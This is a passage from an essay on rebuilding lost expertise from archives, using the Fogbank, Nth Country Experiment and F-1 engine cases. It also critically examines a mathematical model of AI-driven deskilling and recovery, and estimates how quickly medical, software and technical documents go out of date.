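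NNSA recognised the danger and planned to build a new plant by March 2005, which would give its staff two years to relearn the process. They would practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and NNSA would also consider a substitute material. But work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the money went to other programmes, and resumed only in 2004. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and so was confident that it could make it again. It had itself warned against this assumption in a review of an earlier warhead programme.

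In March 2007 the staff found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort named "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was not ready until September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing the production process, $23 million to NNSA's resumed work on the substitute, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

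Following the old process more carefully would not have solved the problem. "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 Los Alamos article cited in NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, reports that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity, which the modern process removed during purification. The finished material depended on that impurity. The workers in the 1980s had not known this, so they could not have recorded it or explained it after they retired. The new staff had to discover this by investigating why their batches were different.

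In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for Fogbank. The agency said it had closed the plant in the early 1990s, before anyone planned the refurbishment, and then faced the usual difficulties of starting a complex production line from nothing. It conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made this harder, but said it had solved all the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

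The two accounts can largely be reconciled, because an organisation can keep a recipe and still not know which parts of it matter. GAO's figures also support NNSA on one point, since the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed. With the full two years, the staff might have found the impurity on schedule. Both sides also had interests at stake. Supporters of a new warhead had cited the Fogbank trouble as a reason to build it, while NukeWatch, which favours disarmament, cited the recovery as a reason not to.

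Trained people with a few records, a pilot plant and some money did relearn how to make the material. The records gave them only a starting point, and they worked out the rest by experimenting. NNSA announced in 2009 that it had been making the material successfully since spring 2008.

### Three physicists and a library

The strongest evidence for documents comes from an American government experiment in the 1960s to find out how easily another country could design a nuclear weapon. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how Livermore recruited three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. They had to produce a credible design using only unclassified literature. The exercise became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be the last, or *n*th, to get the bomb.

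The physicists started in a university library, worked part-time for about three years, and submitted their design in 1967. After they toured to explain their work to officials and scientists, a weapons designer finally told them that the device would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima's. Nautilus concludes that access to nuclear material, rather than scientific know-how, limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

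The three participants had several advantages that made the experiment an easier test of learning from documents. They had doctorates in physics, so they could follow technical literature and notice when it was inconsistent. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which one of them later called their big advantage over the scientists of the 1940s. And they had help from experts they never met. When they wanted to know the result of a test, they sent a written description through an intermediary to experienced weapons designers, who calculated what would have happened and sent back the answer.

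Those answers could have saved the physicists years by showing them which ideas were wrong, which is much of what a good teacher does. A town that distrusts its AI has no such anonymous experts, except perhaps the AI itself, and a trainee who asked it would be relying on the answers she had set out to avoid.

Nobody built the device designed in the Nth Country Experiment, either. A design on paper doesn't show whether a workshop could make the parts, whether the materials would behave as described, or how many attempts it would take to find out. The physicists who planned Los Alamos in 1942 thought these matters were minor and underestimated the staff needed by a factor of about seventy. NNSA already had a proven warhead design when it was held up by the difficulty of making Fogbank, one of the warhead's materials. The Nth Country Experiment is therefore good evidence that educated people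 can recover theory and design from a library, but weak evidence that they can recover manufacturing.

### An engine with good records

The F-1 engine is a civilian case in which much more survived. Five of these engines lifted each Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. According to SpaceNews, 65 of them flew between 1967 and 1973. Many drawings survived, although people sometimes say that NASA lost the plans. In the late 1960s the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, also ran a programme to record how it made the engines in case anyone wanted to restart production.

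About forty years later, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama wanted to understand the engine because they were developing a new heavy rocket. According to NASA, most of the young engineers on the team had not been born when the Saturn V flew. They had diagrams and old films, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013), but they still took the engine apart to see how it worked. They used one engine from storage at Marshall and another, in nearly perfect condition, from the Smithsonian museum in Washington.

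Workers had built each F-1 largely by hand and made small adjustments that the drawings didn't show. The team therefore scanned the parts to make accurate computer models of the engine as built. They also refurbished and fired the gas generator, a burner that drives the engine's pumps. One firing, on 10 January 2013, lasted 20 seconds. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket* reports a series of eleven firings. NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center* adds that modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s.

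Having the original engine let the team check drawings against the metal and find changes that nobody had written down. But they restored an old part rather than making a new one, and they never planned to fly the engine. Welding a new F-1 by the old methods would have been a much harder test of the records, and NASA had no reason to attempt it.

### What made the difference

The table compares the four cases on the factors that seem to have mattered most.

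| | TEA laser | Fogbank | Nth Country | F-1 engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of the learners | Working physicists | Professional scientists and engineers | Doctorates in physics, no weapons experience | Professional rocket engineers |
| Records | Many papers, with details withheld or unknown | Few | Public literature only | Extensive, but without some changes made by hand |
| Surviving artefacts | Working lasers in other laboratories | A pilot plant, and old material in existing warheads | None to examine | Two original engines |
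| Feedback from tests | Quick and clear | Slow and expensive | Mostly calculated by experts | Eleven firings of one part |
| Access to veterans | Yes, in every success | Very little | Indirect, through the calculated answers | Some were still alive |
| Result | Working copies, but none from text alone | Production restored, a year late | A credible design that nobody built | One old part restored and fired |

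None of the learners in these four cases succeeded with documents alone. Where veterans were scarce, as with Fogbank, tests and surviving equipment partly made up for the shortage. In the Nth Country Experiment, the learners had no object to study, but experts gave them feedback. Good records helped the learners find answers faster, but they always had another way to discover their mistakes. Four cases are too few to separate the factors, and people wrote about these ones because something striking happened.

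The first row may be the most worrying for a town, because all the learners were already professionals, so these cases give no direct evidence about beginners. Dennis gives the example of American physicists in the 1930s, many of whom had built radios as a hobby and had learned to solder, read circuit diagrams and find faults long before they joined a weapons project. A report on their later work would hardly have mentioned these skills. If AI had done the repairs in a town for twenty years, its trainees might lack everyday abilities that the writer of an old manual assumed every reader had.

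Documents seem best at restoring theory, calculation and design. A reader can work through the chemistry of chlorination, do the exercises and check her results against the answers in the book. Documents can also restore many practical procedures, as long as a learner can test the result quickly and cheaply. Water operators, for example, use the jar test to choose a dose of aluminium sulphate. The trainee fills several beakers with river water, adds a different amount of the chemical to each, stirs them and sees which one clears best. A manual can describe this in a page. A trainee who does it badly wastes a few beakers of water and can try again the same afternoon.

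Skills of hand, eye and ear are harder to rebuild from documents alone. A new pump operator can read in a manual that she should investigate unusual noises, but she first has to know the usual ones. Few pumps fail in a year, so she also has few chances to hear a failing one. A trainee radiologist can learn from a textbook why a tumour casts a shadow, but seeing a faint shadow among the ribs takes practice on many films, with feedback on which guesses were right.

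An archive can supply some of that practice if it contains more than text. A trainee could interpret each X-ray in ChestX-ray14 and then check its label, without a living teacher. Some of the labels are wrong, and this would not be as good as sitting beside a radiologist, but it would teach the trainee to recognize visual signs in a way that reading can't. Recordings of healthy and failing pumps could similarly teach someone to hear faults. For perceptual skills, labelled examples are probably more valuable than another textbook.

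Instruments can also replace some tacit skill. When the DNA-copying method PCR was new, according to Dennis, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers then built the skill into a machine, and users now need only learn to run it. Similarly, a meter lets a beginner measure cloudiness that earlier operators judged by eye. But the skill then depends on the machine. An AI that reads X-rays is an extreme case of the same process, which is how the hospital lost its radiologists. A town would therefore do well to choose instruments that it can repair and calibrate without AI.

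No document can supply a fact that its author didn't know, such as the importance of the impurity in Fogbank or of the transformer in the laser. Veterans may not know such facts either, though they sometimes pass them on unknowingly when they order from the same supplier or insist on an old habit they can't justify. The best protection is a sample of something that works. The Fogbank staff could compare their batches with the old material, and the trainee could compare her treated water with water taken when the plant was running well. An archive that keeps samples, spare parts and measurements from normal operation gives learners something to check their work against when the instructions fail.

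The trainee has one advantage over the people in these cases, since her plant still exists and works. She can follow the pipes, open a spare pump and compare the manual with the equipment, as the NASA engineers did. She can also watch what the AI does and test some of it in beakers, without relying on its explanations. But she can't learn by trial and error on the town's drinking water, because one bad dose could make thousands of people ill. For emergencies such as a chlorine leak or a flooded intake, she would need old accounts of accidents and a safe place to rehearse.

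## How much could an archive speed up recovery?

The Fogbank staff took several years to relearn their process, but nobody knows how much longer they would have needed without records. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) provides equations that could be used to estimate such a difference. The equations describe how people lose a skill as they hand work over to AI, and how slowly they might regain it. The paper warns about dependence on AI and mentions documentation only in passing, so using its model to value a pre-AI archive goes beyond its original purpose.

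### How the model works

The model follows two quantities. Capability, *H*, runs from 0, when nobody can do the work, to 1, when people are fully competent. Delegation, *D*, is the share of the work that people leave to AI. Capability changes over time as follows:

d*H*/d*t* = *a*(*H* + *e*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*

The part before the minus sign is learning, and the learning rate *a* sets its speed. People learn only from work they do themselves, hence the factor (1 − *D*). The factor (1 − *H*) slows learning as they approach mastery. The factor (*H* + *e*) makes learning depend on what they already know, as learning calculus depends on knowing algebra. The small number *e* is their capacity to relearn from almost nothing, through education or training. The part after the minus sign is forgetting. People lose skill in proportion to how much they have and how much work they delegate, and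 *b* sets the rate.

In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are, and they also copy each other. As they lose skill, the AI's advantage grows, so they delegate more. In simulations of 100 people, Park and colleagues found that this loop sets in quite suddenly as the AI's capability rises. The group kept more than 80 percent of its capability with an AI at 80 percent of expert level, but only 16 percent with an AI at 90 percent.

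The loop ends with no skill (*H* = 0) and full delegation (*D* = 1), a state that Park and colleagues call nearly irreversible. While people delegate everything, (1 − *D*) is zero and they learn nothing, however large *e* is. If they then stop delegating, they have no skill to build on, so only *e* can get them started, and if *e* is exactly zero they never recover. The researchers compare this with *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. Its genome shrank from about 4,300 genes to 580 because its host took over many of its functions, and it has no spare copy of the lost genes.

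A society can keep a backup of its expertise in an archive. In the model, the archive's documents would mainly affect *e*. Park and colleagues recommend using training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep *e* above roughly 0.10, but they don't separate their effects.

### Recovery after the AI is withdrawn

Suppose people stop using the AI altogether, so that *D* = 0. The forgetting term disappears, leaving

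d*H*/d*t* = *a*(*H* + *e*)(1 − *H*)

To find how long recovery takes, move everything containing *H* to one side and split the fraction in two:

[1/(*H* + *e*) + 1/(1 − *H*)] d*H* = *a*(1 + *e*) d*t*

Both parts integrate to logarithms. Starting from no capability at all, the time to reach a level *h* is

*t* = ln[(*h* + *e*) / (*e*(1 − *h*))] / (*a*(1 + *e*))

The table gives the time to reach half capability, both in general and for *a* = 0.05, the value used in the simulations. The last column shows 1/(*ae*), which Park and colleagues give as the timescale of recovery.

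| *e* | Time to half capability | With *a* = 0.05 | 1/(*ae*) with *a* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9/*a* | 138 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.6/*a* | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.3/*a* | 45 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 1.4/*a* | 29 | 80 |

Park and colleagues' own sensitivity test agrees with the shorter times. It gives a recovery time of 28.0 time units at *e* = 0.25 and 77.8 at *e* = 0.01. The same calculation comes within half a percent of both figures if capability starts at 0.01 instead of zero and rises to 0.5. But their supplement gives a time from zero to half capability of about 2,000 units at *e* = 0.01, which is about 22 times too long.

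The figure of 2,000 is how long people would need to reach full capability if they kept learning at their initial rate. In the model they speed up, because each bit of skill makes the next easier to acquire. At half capability they learn about 25 times as fast as at zero. Recovery time therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/*e*, so making *e* ten times smaller adds about 46 units instead of multiplying the time by ten.

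At the baseline settings in Park and colleagues' model, recovery takes only slightly longer than the original loss, although they write that it is orders of magnitude slower. With *b* at 0.03, people who delegate everything take about 153 units of time to fall from full capability to 1 percent. Without AI, they would take about 182 units to climb from zero to 99 percent, even with *e* at 0.01. Park and colleagues also say that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. But if *a* were low enough for half recovery to take two centuries, *b* would be proportionally low at the baseline ratio, and a decade of delegation would reduce capability by only about 13 percent.

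An archive that raised *e* from 0.01 to 0.1 would halve the time to half capability, and one that raised it to 0.25 would cut that time by more than two-thirds. The proportion of time saved is smaller for people who need to be very good. Reaching 90 percent capability would take 135 units of time at *e* = 0.01 and 61 at *e* = 0.25.

When *e* = 0.01, doubling the learning speed, *a*, saves about as much time as multiplying the starting level, *e*, by ten. Park and colleagues treat documentation as part of *e*, but some documents might also raise *a*. A textbook would mostly help a trainee radiologist get started, while practice on labelled X-rays could speed up her learning long after that. A small archive with many exercises might therefore be more useful than a huge one without them.

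### What happens if people keep delegating

The short recovery times depend on *D* staying at zero. If people keep delegating a fixed share of the work, learning and forgetting eventually balance. With the baseline settings and *e* at 0.01, people who delegate a fifth of the work settle at 85 percent of full capability, and those who delegate half settle at 41 percent. Those who delegate four-fifths never get above 1 percent. When *D* is above roughly *a*/(*a* + *b*), or 62.5 percent, beginners forget faster than they learn.

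A better archive helps only a little beyond that point. Raising *e* to 0.25 would lift people who delegate four-fifths of the work to 14 percent of full capability, but it wouldn't help people who delegate everything. In this model, then, people stay trapped mostly because they keep delegating, which is one reason Park and colleagues want people to do some work regularly without AI.

Delegation is also hard to keep at zero, because the AI's advantage is greatest when relearning begins. Suppose the AI matches human experts and beginners let it do 1 percent of their work. With the baseline settings, that share would grow to half in about eight time units, long before the beginners had learned much. The equation leaves out distrust, which might make people delegate less.

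The town with the water plant can't switch its AI off, since nobody else can run the plant yet. The model uses a single *D* for the work as a whole, but in practice the plant's delegation can differ from the trainee's. Her learning depends on the share of her own exercises that she leaves to the AI, so the AI could go on dosing the town's water while she does all her own jar tests and takes apart a spare pump by herself.

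### Where the forgetting rates come from

To estimate *b*, Park and colleagues took one figure for lost skill from each of several studies and assumed steady exponential decline, so that *b* = −ln(1 − loss)/time. The four main cases are these:

| Skill | Loss | Period | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy with AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
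| Finding the way with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying with an autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

These fits can't test the equation, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because any single loss over any period would give some value of *b*. When both rates are expressed per month, the colonoscopy rate alone is more than 40 times the flying rate. Park and colleagues say the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but they compare a rate per session with a rate per month.

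In a school study, Bastani and colleagues found that students who had practised with GPT-4 did 17 percent worse than a control group in an exam without AI. This probably wasn't forgetting, since the students may never have learned the material. A version of the GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the gap.

The flying figure appears to come from Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. Six of the 16, or 38 percent, failed to fly the published heading after breaking off a landing. With so few pilots, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 15 to 65 percent. Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier, so they couldn't measure a decline. Park and colleagues assume that nearly all the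 pilots could once do the task, and so count the 38 percent failure rate as a 38 percent loss of capability.

The pilots had also kept some skills much better than others. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even though most rarely practised without any automation. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what came next and working out which instrument had failed. Those whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying made more navigation errors. A single *H* can't represent this pattern. Other evidence on pilots' handling skills is also less reassuring. Park and colleagues cite *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots, to support the view that motor skills last, but according to its full title, automation erodes fine-motor flying skills.

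In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes and retested 13 of them about three years later. Spatial memory declined more in the drivers who had used GPS more in the meantime. Park and colleagues convert the correlation of −0.68 into a loss of about 30 percent. But the correlation measures only how consistently heavier users declined more, and it would be the same if everyone's loss were half as large.

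The colonoscopy studies are the most useful for understanding recovery, because one of them followed doctors after the AI was gone. The figure in the model comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their hospitals introduced AI that points out possible growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4 percent of the time before the introduction and 22.4 percent after. The comparison wasn't randomised and covered only three months on either side, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

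Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers found no significant loss of skill after the removal. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before they had AI and in 27.2 percent after they lost it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, because Budzyń's team measured it while the doctors were still using AI for other patients.

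If so, recovery from a small loss can be quick. But the Norwegian results are also compatible with a lasting decline of nearly a fifth among the experienced doctors. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. None of the doctors came close to zero capability, where *e* would matter most.

### What the school tests can support

Park and colleagues' main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international exam for 15-year-olds. They used internet adoption in 15 countries as a stand-in for delegation and fitted the capability equation to 102 average scores from 2003 to 2022. The equation used three fitted numbers and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in scores. Two simpler models matched the scores more closely, but they used 16 and 30 fitted numbers and did worse on a standard measure that penalises complexity.

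That comparison may make the equation look better than it is. The equation needs each country's starting score to predict later ones, and its three shared numbers can't include 15 starting scores, so these presumably came from the data, whereas the exponential model's 15 starting levels were counted as fitted numbers. If so, much of the 94.6 percent may only reflect that countries with high scores in 2003 still had fairly high scores later.

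The timing also fits poorly. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, average mathematics scores in the same 23 member countries stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018, even as internet use spread, and then dropped sharply. The model's largest error for the OECD average, 5.1 points, came in 2018, just before the drop. The pandemic began soon after 2018, but scores fell by another 9 points between 2022 and 2025.

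Internet access is a weak proxy for delegating mathematics to a machine, and nearly all the pupils in the fitted data took the test before ChatGPT existed. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that by 2025, 46 percent of students in member countries were using AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Each round also tests new pupils, so a falling average means that later pupils learned less, and can't show whether anyone forgot what they had learned.

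The fitted learning rate is another reason not to apply the results to a trainee. Park and colleagues estimate *a* at 0.013. If the time unit is a year, as the data suggest, recovery to half capability would take about 350 years at *e* = 0.01 and 110 at *e* = 0.25. But the same value implies that an average pupil in 2003 who delegated nothing would have gained only about 2.4 points a year, whereas the OECD estimates that 15-year-olds typically gain about 20. The fitted *a* seems to describe slow change in national averages, which is a poor guide to how fast a person can learn.

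No country in the data withdrew a technology, so the scores can't test recovery either. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their rates of decay but not the sudden collapse or the trap, which remain hypotheses.

No one has measured *e* for any archive. The researchers base the value of 0.25 on what individuals retain, citing work on how well people remember Spanish decades after studying it at school. The value of 0.01 represents an institution's loss of a skill. Neither describes a trainee who never had the skill but has a good collection of books. An experiment could estimate *e* for such a trainee by giving randomly chosen beginners different collections, keeping AI away from them and testing them every few weeks. Their earliest progress would depend on *a* times *e*, and their later progress mostly on *a*, so tests over a long enough period could distinguish the two.

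### Accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied people who had to work again without a system they relied on. A Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees had used a specialised program for over a decade to account for fixed assets, such as machinery, that lose value over the years. Finnish rules let a company record this loss differently in its accounts and its tax return, and small mismatches can build up until they are very hard to trace. The program handled all of this and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left people to do much of the work in spreadsheets.

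The accountants had trusted the old program and rarely opened its built-in explanations. One had forgotten some of the manual procedures, and another had never learned them. When the company planned the new system, they couldn't list everything it had to do because they didn't know everything the old one did. Managers left out a feature they took for a luxury, which allocated certain depreciation differences to the company's assets. Nobody made these allocations for two years, and the accountants noticed only when the balance sheet didn't match.

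The model doesn't account for this case because it assumes that people do, and learn from, whatever work the AI doesn't. Here the software had stopped doing a task and no human had taken it over. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) cites the case in arguing that removing a system doesn't by itself restore the human ability it displaced. A pre-AI manual could be valuable to a town simply as a list of jobs that somebody has to do.

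The accountants regained much of their ability by reading the regulations and the professional literature, discussing problems together and writing new manuals for themselves and later employees. The company also helped by sending them on courses and paying the old program's maker to advise on the hardest cases. One accountant went from spending a little of their time on fixed assets to spending most of it on them. The accountants' manager disliked the change but thought they understood the work better.

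Rinta-Kahila and colleagues spoke to only three people who had used both systems, and did not measure how long recovery took, so the case gives no value for *a* or *e*. The accountants also started from a favourable position, since they knew general accounting and could still hire experts.

They also still had the old program installed, so they could look up past cases and compare its results with their own. They copied its tax form into a spreadsheet to work out its logic. They trusted the program's output, so they could use it as an answer key. The town's trainee couldn't rely on her AI's past work in the same way because the AI is distrusted, so she would need worked examples and plant records from before it took over.

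## How fast does an archive go out of date?

The trainee's manuals and plant records age while the town relies on its AI. If the archive stops at November 2022 and she opens it in 2045, everything in it is at least 22 years old. Whether she can still rely on a page depends on its shelf life, the time a document stays a safe guide to present practice.

### How a page goes out of date

Later evidence refutes some of what old books teach. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) describes thigh-length compression stockings, which national stroke guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots. In a 2009 trial with about 2,500 stroke patients, 10 percent of those who wore the stockings developed clots in deep veins, compared with 10.5 percent of those who didn't. Adverse events were also more common among the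 wearers (5 percent versus 1 percent). A nurse who learned from a 2008 textbook would fit the stockings, and nothing in the book would show her that they don't help.

Other pages describe a method that still works but is no longer the best one. Some water plants now have instruments in the pipes that help adjust the dose of aluminium sulphate continuously, but the jar test in an old manual still finds a dose that clears the water. A trainee who knows only the jar test will work more slowly and may waste chemicals, but she may also understand the process better because she can watch it happen in a beaker.

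A page can also accurately describe equipment, software or rules that are no longer in use. A trainee will usually notice when equipment or software has changed, because the switch isn't there or the program stops with an error, but she may not notice when a rule has. A US water manual from 2000 gives the legal limit for arsenic as 50 micrograms per litre, which was correct at the time. The limit has been 10 since 2006, and she couldn't tell from the look or taste of water with 30 micrograms per litre that it is now over the limit.

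An old equipment manual can be more useful than a new one. If a plant still has a pump from 1998, a trainee needs the 1998 instructions, and a newer edition could mislead her.

Some subjects are missing from old material. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency set the first legally binding national limits for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water. A trainee who reads only older documents will find no binding national limit, rather than an outdated one. Gaps like this also grow with time.

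### Medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of how long advice stays current, because medical advice rests on trials and researchers can track new ones. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 systematic reviews, which are articles that gather the trials on a question and combine their results. The reviews were published between 1995 and 2005, each on a particular drug, device or procedure. The researchers judged a review worth updating if later evidence changed whether a main result was statistically significant, changed the size of an effect by at least half, added caveats that would affect a doctor's decisions, or gave new information about harm.

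Such a signal appeared for 57 of the reviews, and the median time before one appeared was 5.5 years. For 23 reviews it took less than two years. Seven were already out of date on publication, because reviewers often finish searching for trials more than a year before a journal publishes the result. At any given age, reviews on heart disease and circulation were about 2.7 times as likely as the others to need updating. Subject specialists did not take part in these judgements, so some of the signals may have mattered less to practising doctors than they seemed to.

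Recommendations in clinical guidelines can last longer. Of 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines issued in 2008 and 2009, 92 percent were still valid a year after the original search for evidence, and 78 percent after four years. The assessors often disagreed about whether new evidence was important enough to require an update, so a different panel might have reached different figures.

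For a new disease, advice changes much faster. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* examined 1,182 recommendations from 26 "living" guidelines, which their writers revise as evidence arrives. The recommendations lasted a median of 739 days overall, 354 days for those about treatments and 739 for those about how to organise services. Busy research fields fall in between. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that reviews in such fields stay current for a median of just under three years. Its researchers repeated their search on nerve pain in animals after three years and had 11,000 new publications to screen.

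Studies of medical reversals come closer to measuring how much old advice was wrong. A reversal occurs when a randomised trial shows that a practice doctors already use is no better than an earlier or lesser treatment. Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched three leading journals, two from 2003 to 2017 and the third from 2011 to 2017. They found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13 percent.

The 13 percent is a share of the trials, not the share of medical practice that is wrong. Many of the trials tested new treatments, which can't be reversals. Of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, 24 percent found reversals. But researchers probably prefer to test practices they already doubt, so the share among all established practices could be much lower. Systematic reviews confirmed only about half of the reversals, and for the rest the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

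The rate also depends on the specialty. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in 1,542 trials published in leading cancer journals between 2009 and 2018, or 4 percent of all the trials and about 13 percent of those that tested established practices.

For the trainee radiologist, these figures apply more to how doctors manage a tumour than to how it looks. Ribs and lungs look the same on film as they did in 2015, although an atlas from that year has no images of COVID-19 pneumonia.

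### Software

Programmers often expect technical advice to go out of date within a few years, but how long it stays current is hard to measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, studied the question-and-answer site that GitHub copied into its Tech Tree. They searched readers' comments for words such as "deprecated" and "out of date" and found 52,177 answers that readers had apparently called obsolete. They then examined a random sample of 669 answers that were actually obsolete.

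Of the obsolete answers in the sample, 63.8 percent were "legacy", meaning they still worked for somebody, usually a person with an older version of the software. The rest were "invalid" and no longer worked. The most common causes of obsolescence were changes in outside libraries (packages of ready-made code), at 31.7 percent, and in programming languages, at 30.9 percent. Dead links and other outdated references accounted for 15.5 percent. Every obsolete answer about a communication protocol was invalid, since computers have to follow the same protocol to exchange data.

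These results don't show how long an answer stays current, partly because many of the answers were probably obsolete when they were posted. In 58.4 percent of cases, a reader pointed out the problem within 24 hours of posting. Comments also miss most of the answers that go out of date. Even for node.js, the topic with the highest rate, readers had flagged only 0.36 percent of answers.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better check using RFCs, the numbered documents that define how the internet works. Half of the 21,591 answers that mentioned an RFC referred to one that a newer RFC had since replaced. Users had updated only 611 of those answers.

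Readers often post corrections in the comments rather than editing the answer. In 44.8 percent of the sample, a comment contained an updated solution, but users had edited the answer itself in only 20.5 percent. An archive that kept the answers but dropped the comments to save space would lose much of what a learner needs to use the answers safely.

Attempts to rerun old programs have often failed, though age may not be the main reason. In 2019 João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues reported trying to run about 860,000 Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine code with text and results) from GitHub. Roughly a quarter ran without errors, and 4 percent gave the same results as before. In 2022 Ana Trisovic and colleagues reported trying about 9,000 research scripts written in R, and 74 percent failed at first. After an automatic clean-up, 56 percent still failed. Many of these programs relied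 on a library or a file that the programmer hadn't supplied, so they might have failed on another computer even when they were new.

An archive of code therefore needs the matching versions of the libraries, the language and the operating system. For example, the developers of Python, one of the most popular languages, ended support for version 2 in January 2020, a month before GitHub made its Arctic copy. The line `print "hello"` works in version 2 but causes an error in version 3, which requires brackets around the text. The error message explains the problem, so a beginner can fix it in a minute, but a reader gets no such warning about a medical practice that has since been reversed.

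### Mathematics, mechanics and building codes

Nobody seems to have run a survival study on undergraduate mathematics, perhaps because few results would turn out to have been overturned. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that once a theorem is proven it stays proven. Mathematicians do make mistakes, but *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* observes that flawed proofs of true claims seem to be much more common than false claims. A student with an old calculus book may occasionally meet a bad argument but will rarely learn a false result. The outdated parts are mostly practical, such as instructions for looking up logarithms in a table.

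Classical mechanics has lasted almost as well, even though physicists have known since 1905 that it is only approximate. For a car at 30 metres a second, the correction from Einstein's relativity is about five parts in a million billion. The trainee can use a waterworks manual from 1930 to correctly calculate the pressure under ten metres of water.

A rule goes out of date on the day its replacement takes effect. The International Building Code, the model for most American building law, comes out in a new edition every three years, and states and cities decide when to adopt it and what to change. The 2018 edition may be law in one town and the 2024 edition in the next. Once a town switches, the old edition is no longer a safe guide to new construction there, even if most of its clauses are the same.

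Building codes are easier for a beginner to handle than medical textbooks, because the cover shows the edition and local law specifies which edition applies. She still needs a current source for that law. Old editions also remain useful for repairs, since inspectors often judge an existing building by the code in force when it was built.

### Ten and twenty years on

The median from Shojania and colleagues can give a rough idea of how much of an archive stays current. Suppose half of all items need updating within 5.5 years, half of the remainder within the next 5.5, and so on. The share still current after *t* years is then

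2^(−*t*/5.5)

At this rate, 28 percent of items are still current after 10 years and 8 percent after 20. By 2045, 22 years after the cut-off date, the share has halved four times, to one item in sixteen. The table applies the same calculation to the other medical figures. The 11-year figure for Spanish guidelines is extrapolated from four years of data.

| Kind of document | Half need updating within | Still current after 10 years | Still current after 20 years |
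|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 guideline recommendations | 2 years | 3% | 0.1% |
| Reviews in busy research fields | 3 years | 10% | 1% |
| Systematic reviews of treatments | 5.5 years | 28% | 8% |
| Spanish guideline recommendations | 11 years | 53% | 28% |

The constant rate fits the early data from Shojania and colleagues quite well. At that rate, 12 percent of reviews would need updating within a year and 22 percent within two, and they found 15 and 23 percent. The rate is doubtful beyond the first few years. The COVID-19 recommendations didn't follow it. A quarter had gone out of date by day 332, half by day 739 and three-quarters by day 781. At a constant rate, going from half to three-quarters would have taken another two years instead of six weeks. The guideline writers presumably revised or withdrew many recommendations at about the same time.

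A mixture of subjects also breaks the pattern. Suppose half the items in an archive have a median shelf life of 2 years and the other half 24 years. About half of the collection is still current after 5.5 years, as before. But 39 percent is still current after 10 years and 28 percent after 20, because nearly all the items still current by then come from the longer-lived half. An old archive that covers both basic science and current treatments should therefore stay current longer than its first few years suggest.

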